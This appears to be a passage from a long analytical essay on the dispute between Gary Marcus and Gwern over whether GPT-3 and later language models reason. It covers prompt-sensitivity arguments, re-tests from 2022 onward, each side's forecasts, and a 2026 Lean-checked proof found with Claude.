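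The list also contains evidence against the article's broadest claim, that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". In one long prompt, a hotel keeper gives a walker directions to a bridge and says that anyone who reaches Gloucester, the town with a huge Masonic lodge, has gone too far. The walker daydreams on the way, then looks up and sees a granite building with a Masonic sign. At both temperature settings, GPT-3's continuations placed the walker in Gloucester, having missed the bridge. Marcus and Davis called the temperature-0 version one of GPT-3's more impressive successes. Connecting the sign with a remark from the previous paragraph is close to the kind of tracking that Marcus had found missing in GPT-2.

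GPT-3 failed other prompts at both settings, including all four that asked what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. For a lunar eclipse, it described the Moon's shadow crossing the Earth, which is what the astronaut would see during a solar eclipse.

### Gwern's reply

Gwern's central principle is that sampling can prove that a model has some piece of knowledge but cannot prove that it lacks it. The test is "whether any prompt works", not whether a given one does. He stated this principle before Marcus and Davis published their article. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, includes a quotation of it from 18 July, five weeks earlier. Arram Sabeti, another early user, took the same view in July in *GPT-3* (2020), after running four slightly different story prompts five times each and getting work of very different quality.

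The principle rests on the fact that most questions have many wrong answers and few right ones, so a right answer is hard to produce by luck, while a wrong one can have many causes. Gwern compares this to giving a child an IQ test. A child who dislikes the examiner can easily fail on purpose but can hardly get a top score by accident. He also cites surveys in which about 4% of people agree that lizard people rule the earth, which nobody takes as evidence that those people understand nothing.

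Another cause of GPT-3's wrong answers is that OpenAI trained it to continue text, not to be correct. Gwern thinks of it as always playing a role and guessing from the prompt what sort of writer to imitate. Summers-Stay similarly told Marcus and Davis that GPT-3 was like an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever they don't know. Marcus and Davis quoted this as a reason not to trust GPT-3.

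When GPT-3 made a mistake, Gwern first looked for four causes. The text might be too long for GPT-3's 2,048-token window, or the prompt might be poor. Splitting the text into tokens might have hidden information the task required, such as the spelling of a word, or random sampling might have picked an unlikely continuation. He considered that language models might be unable to do the task only after ruling these out.

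His best evidence about prompts comes from benchmarks. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored below chance on it in the original evaluation by Brown and colleagues, but better prompting raised the score above 70%, compared with a record of about 85% for other systems. A single prompt format cannot contain the answers to a whole benchmark, so a rise this large is good evidence that GPT-3 had an ability the first format failed to bring out.

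Gwern also corrected individual failures that critics had published. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti had reported that GPT-3 could solve x + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 for x + 40000 = 100000. Gwern added commas to the numbers, set a low temperature, had the software keep the most probable of 20 completions, and got 60,000.

Gwern criticised Marcus and Davis by name for using AI Dungeon. The game's developers had trained its model further on text adventures, altered prompts behind the scenes, and used GPT-2 for the first reply to a custom prompt to stop people using the game as a back door to GPT-3. Summers-Stay tested GPT-3 itself on the questions that AI Dungeon had failed, and Gwern pointed out that it solved half of them.

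This objection affects the choice of questions but not the marks, because all 157 results came from GPT-3. Marcus and Davis meant to keep only questions that were hard for GPT-3, but they had screened them with a different system. They also wrote many of the prompts in the second person to suit the game AI Dungeon. The same objection applies to the LessWrong re-run, although GPT-3 did well there despite the disadvantage.

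The wording matters because a bare story opening contains no request for a correct answer. In one published failure, the prompt describes a defence lawyer who is due in court and finds that their suit trousers are stained. The lawyer's bathing suit, however, is clean, stylish, expensive French couture and was a birthday present from Isabel. At both settings, GPT-3 continued the story by having the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

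Gwern discussed a variant someone had posted on OpenAI's Slack, in which a clean French cat replaces the bathing suit and "lawyer" is misspelled. He thought nobody should be surprised if GPT-3 has the lawyer wear the cat. He argued that the second-person narration suggests a game or a comedy, and the typo suggests a careless writer. The description of the cat is also almost as long as that of the stained trousers, and writers seldom describe something at length unless it is going to matter. Gwern based this argument on how the prompt reads and did not support it there with a reworded version that GPT-3 got right.

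He is probably right about the lawyer. Marcus and Davis themselves thought that the phrase about the clean bathing suit had misled GPT-3, and a human novelist might well continue the joke from that opening. Asking directly whether a lawyer should wear a bathing suit to court would have been a better test of GPT-3's knowledge. The grape juice story has a similar weakness, because a character who can't smell the drink sounds like the victim in a poisoning. But genre doesn't explain the eclipses well, or a party story in which GPT-3 lost track of one of the guests.

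Gwern's other three causes explain only some of the failures. The context window explains none of them, because every prompt fit within it. Tokenization caused at least one. GPT-3 got a subtraction about jurors wrong when the prompt ended in a stray space, and got it right when Summers-Stay removed the space. Random sampling may explain many of the failures at Summers-Stay's preferred settings, which resemble the ones Gwern recommended for creative writing. But it cannot explain the 29 failures at temperature 0, and Gwern advised a low temperature for questions with a right answer.

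### What would count as failure

If there is always another prompt to try, no finite number of wrong answers can show that GPT-3 lacks an ability. One LessWrong commenter gave GPT-3 a puzzle about invented words, in which all "blargs" are "schminky" but not the reverse. The first reply impressed the commenter, but several more attempts produced nonsense. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to act like a dumb human, a conclusion that no result could have counted against.

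Searching for a prompt that works can also put the tester's knowledge into the result, because someone who keeps rewording a question until the answer is right must already know the answer. A model guessing at random between two options will be right at least once in five tries about 97% of the time. Gwern also suggested asking GPT-3 to double-check its answers, but a tester who does this only after mistakes is telling it which answers to change. One remedy is to choose a prompt using some questions, then score it on others and count every attempt.

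In practice Gwern did sometimes conclude that an ability was missing. He argued that GPT-3 could not rhyme beyond pairs of words it had memorised, because tokens hide how words sound, and he predicted that no clever prompt would fix this. Many users tried to prove him wrong and failed. He also gave GPT-3 examples of a parity problem, which has the answer 0 or 1, and checked the probability it gave each answer. The probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added, so he concluded that GPT-3 was learning nothing from them.

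These cases suggest that failure is good evidence of a missing ability if people have searched hard for a prompt that works, especially if the cause is also known or the model's probabilities show no trace of the right answer. Marcus and Davis's tests fall well short of this standard. Partly because their access was limited, they tried most of their prompts in only one wording and ran them twice. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a later reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, Marcus wrote that with so few trials he and Davis could develop at best "a pretty good hunch".

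Marcus does not appear to have answered Gwern by name. But he and Davis had anticipated the argument in MIT Technology Review, where they predicted that "defenders of the faith" would reword the problems until GPT-3 got them right. They answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Someone who doesn't already know whether two liquids are safe to mix can't tell a good prompt from a bad one when asking GPT-3.

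That is a sound objection to relying on GPT-3, and Gwern's principle does not answer it, but it does not count against his claim that GPT-3 had abilities that careless prompts missed. GPT-3 passed 50 of the 75 paired tests if one success in two runs is enough, and 18 if it had to succeed both times. Gwern wanted to know what larger models might become able to do, so an ability that appeared only some of the time was still informative. Marcus wanted a system that people could depend on, and by that standard GPT-3 failed most of the tests.

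## Re-tests, forecasts and the record, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021 and kept improving it. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used a newer version to argue that Marcus's lists of failures soon go out of date. Alexander had predicted that a slightly better model would fix most of the silly mistakes made by DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and a reader had bet against him. Alexander was confident mainly because Marcus's examples had gone out of date.

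### The 2022 re-tests

Alexander began with nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. The newer GPT-3 got five clearly right, including the trophies and the cookies, and two more were arguable. One of its wrong answers put the keys in the narrator's purse, though they had been left in the pub. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each prompt to check whether OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had.

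Alexander then ran the six prompts that MIT Technology Review had printed as failures, and counted four answers as right. In two of those, the thirsty drinker took a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils cranberry juice, and the dinner host took the legs off the table. He gave half credit for the lawyer, who still chose the bathing suit, because GPT-3 added that it would not normally be appropriate in court. The remaining answer was wrong. Jack already has a top in that prompt, but GPT-3 had a friend suggest that he would like "a bottom".

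Alexander credited the improvement to size, but his test could not isolate its effect. OpenAI had also trained the newer version of GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written or ranked, which may have done as much as any other change to make it treat a prompt as a question to answer sensibly.

The choice of prompts was a bigger problem. As Davis and Marcus pointed out, someone who re-runs only the failures can find improvement but never decline. The method will even show improvement in a model that has not changed, because answers vary between runs and some of the original failures were bad luck. The 2020 results suggest how large this effect can be. Summers-Stay ran 75 prompts on the same model at both his preferred settings and temperature 0. Of these, 52 did not succeed at his preferred settings, but 27 of those 52 succeeded at temperature 0. Two of Alexander's six prompts, the dining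 table and the lemonade, had each succeeded once in 2020.

Davis and Marcus therefore ran the whole set again, 80 prompts excluding duplicates, on a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, up from 45% in 2020, which they called a slight improvement. But they found the new answers much less bizarre and variable.

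A gain of five points on 80 prompts could easily be due to chance. Even if the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, so the figures are consistent with anything from a modest decline to a large improvement.

The 45% is also the wrong baseline, because it pools both of the 2020 settings. In 2022 Davis and Marcus used only a temperature of 0.7, as Summers-Stay had in 2020. Compared with his runs, success rose from 31% to 50%, a gain of about two and a half standard errors. The match is not exact, because Summers-Stay had also penalised repeated words, but it is the closest comparison available, and it shows a real improvement at the kind of setting where the old GPT-3 had been most erratic.

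The marking was also strict, and an answer with any error of content failed. In one answer, a diner without a spoon sensibly asks the waiter for one, but Davis and Marcus failed it because it added that a fork would do. They also marked a reasonable answer about a theatre seat as flawed, apparently because GPT-3 then repeated the whole sentence, although they had not penalised repetition in 2020. Strict marking suits a test of reliability, but it hides the change they described, from absurd errors to small ones.

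Some answers did get worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two left and three joined, but its 2022 answer was five. It again placed the daydreaming walker in Gloucester, but its directions led farther north, away from the bridge. It still failed all four eclipse questions. With only one run per prompt, nobody can tell whether GPT-3 had lost an ability or the worse answers were due to chance.

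Davis also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to questions, a popular new technique that had raised GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis 2022) includes prompts he calls "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", one of which is about a cow that died yesterday. Asked when the cow would be alive again, GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born. Asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, it answered no. The case supports both Gwern's principle about prompts and Marcus's complaint about relying on them.

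### The bet and the five-year-old

Marcus replied to Alexander within a day or so. He accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change" because he thought they still lacked cognitive models of the world. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning in a day.

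Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to find many failures too. He disputed the inference from current failures to a permanent limit. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He then asked whether she had a model of the world. One child is weak evidence, and she learns from much besides text, but nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she is missing a component. Marcus therefore needs some further reason to conclude that about GPT-3.

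Alexander also gave probabilities, which Gwern and Marcus rarely did. He estimated a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old.

### GPT-4 and the old prompts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a forum post from soon afterwards, reported that the model answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's post correctly when told to keep its answers short. The test reused Alexander's selection of past failures, which had been online for years. One commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had put the prompts in the training data. Another had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third noted that the published pages mostly contained GPT-3's wrong continuations, so a model that copied them would have repeated the mistakes.

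The full set of 80 would have been a better test, but Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments*, a list that goes up to July 2025, includes no run of it after 2022. Davis had moved on to mathematics, science problems and image generators.

GPT-4 still made mistakes on new problems. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, tested it on 21 varied reasoning problems and remained highly sceptical of its ability to reason. Marcus would probably have won his bet. But Arkoudas also called GPT-4 "a very substantial improvement across the board", which is what Alexander had expected.

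### Gwern's forecasts

In May 2022, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reviewed the previous two years of scaling and looked ahead to the next two. Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent" and made a long list of forecasts. He later added notes on how they had turned out.

| Forecast, May 2022 | Gwern's later note |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | The most important wrong prediction |
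| Neural networks will take over the analysis of tables of data | Largely true |
| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and got sued |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them, without special defences | Not yet proven; researchers dropped the subject |
| Models will keep learning new things without forgetting old ones, simply by continuing to train | Research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice |
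| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's single model for many tasks, may generalise remarkably | Unknown, because Google moved DeepMind on to chatbots |

Gwern's forecast about large companies was wrong because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of 2022. He says he does not feel bad about the error, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a somewhat improved GPT-3 with a convenient web page would be. The excuse is reasonable, and the error was about how companies would behave, not what models could do. His forecast about vision models is more awkward for him, because he expected scale itself to solve a problem and three years later could not show that it had.

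Two of his other forecasts bear more closely on the dispute. He expected more "striking gains" from inner monologue, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and noted in 2025 that the gains were continuing. He also suggested that automated theorem proving was "perhaps" close to an abrupt improvement. He reasoned that language models could now write code, reason in words and draw on mathematics they had read, and that researchers could combine them with tree search, which explores many possible sequences of steps.

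Gwern's forecasts are hard to score because he graded them himself, attached no probabilities and warned that most of what people imagine does not happen within two years. He was right about the general direction of change but often wrong about how it would come about.

### Marcus's forecasts

Marcus had made his best-known forecast two months earlier, in his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that scaling laws measure how well models predict words, not how well they comprehend, and that these laws are observed trends that might stop, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also cited research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wrote that deep learning might already be approaching "a point of diminishing returns".

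In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability. He did argue that in the essay, but he also suggested that progress on reasoning was already slowing, and GPT-4 counted against that suggestion a year after the essay.

In December 2022, Marcus made seven predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He wrote that GPT-4 would amaze people but still make stupid errors, reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world, and state falsehoods fluently. He also predicted that programmers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software, that it would not be AGI, and that aligning it with human values would remain an unsolved problem. His seventh prediction was that within a decade the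 field's attention would shift from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques, including explicit tools for reasoning and planning.

Marcus also predicted that GPT-4 would solve many of the items in earlier tests but still fail on longer and more complex ones. The prediction fits the results on his old prompts and on Arkoudas's new problems, but it is very hard to refute because he did not say how long a problem could be or how many errors would count as unreliable. After the release, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design or training data, so nobody could explain its success or predict its failures.

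In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus judged his main forecasts for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model announced in December 2024. He also wrote that his predictions about GPT-4 had largely held for every model released in 2024, though the seventh was still pending. He correctly forecast, with high confidence, that AGI would not arrive in 2025. Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by then was wrong.

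In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, Marcus later reissued his GPT-4 essay with the number changed and a few lines trimmed, and said so at the end. He took the reuse as a sign that the same problems persisted. They did, but a forecast that fits two models so far apart in ability is a poor guide to how much either can do. The prediction about connecting models to other software has proved the least accurate. By 2026 a language model was writing extremely long formal proofs for another program to check.

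### The Riemann proof and the question of hybrids

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it filled more than 250,000 pages and consisted of millions of lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day.

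In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and did not think current AI could have done it alone. He also credited Lean, which he described as a symbolic AI system, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had written over several years. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that did not carry over to much else.

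Marcus is consistent in calling this a hybrid. In Nautilus he had counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it joined a neural network to tree search, and he had listed formal verification among the advantages of symbols. Claude working with Lean fits the description at least as well as AlphaGo does. The proof also fits his prediction that language models would be combined with explicit tools.

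Gwern can also claim later language models as support for his view. His 2020 essay discussed predicting text, but it also sketched a large pretrained model inside an agent that learns and plans, and later models have moved in that direction. Developers train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the models write long chains of reasoning and run code. In a 2022 remark about theorem proving, Gwern named several of the same techniques, including a form of search that Marcus would call symbolic.

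So both men expected neural networks to be combined with symbolic tools, but they differ over which part does the reasoning. Lean can reject a false step and fill in some routine ones, but it does not devise a proof like this. Lean and mathlib had been available for years without producing one until the language model was added. But without Lean, nobody could have trusted 250,000 pages from a system known to make things up. The neural network did most of what Gwern had said it would, but it needed Lean to supply the reliability that Marcus had said it would lack.

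The arrangement also differs from the design Marcus wanted, which was new architectures with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". Lean sits outside the network and checks the text the network produces. When Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave GPT-4 access to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha and a tool for running code, it often answered without using either. If every neural network with access to ordinary software counts as a hybrid, the prediction that hybrids will win rules out very little. Alexander's version is easier to judge. He gave a 66% chance that AGI will descend from deep learning without a shift towards deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of Marcus's kind.

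The results on the older tests are harder to reconcile with Marcus's view. A proof checker can't determine whether a table will fit through a door, and the forum post on GPT-4 mentions no outside tools. Whatever OpenAI had changed, those answers improved without the explicit record of people and objects that Marcus had thought necessary, unless OpenAI had built one in secret.

### Reliability where answers are hard to check

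Marcus's better argument about the Riemann proof is that success in mathematics, where results are easy to verify, may not carry over to business, biology or robotics, where verification is difficult.

Software has also seen rapid progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months on its largely software tasks, which is difficult to reconcile with Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. But programs, like proofs, can often be tested automatically, so progress there does not refute Marcus's point about other fields. The measure also tracks ability at a 50% success rate, which an employer would not call reliable.

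By November 2026 Marcus was putting more weight on financial arguments. In Marcus (2026), *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published a week before the Riemann proof, he cited studies that had found little return on investment in AI as a sign that language models are unreliable. That evidence is indirect, since a company can also lose money on a reliable tool by overpaying for it or using it badly. He acknowledged an argument that reliability was improving, but answered that it might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. That forecast is about investment returns, and the scaling hypothesis could be true even if investors lose money.
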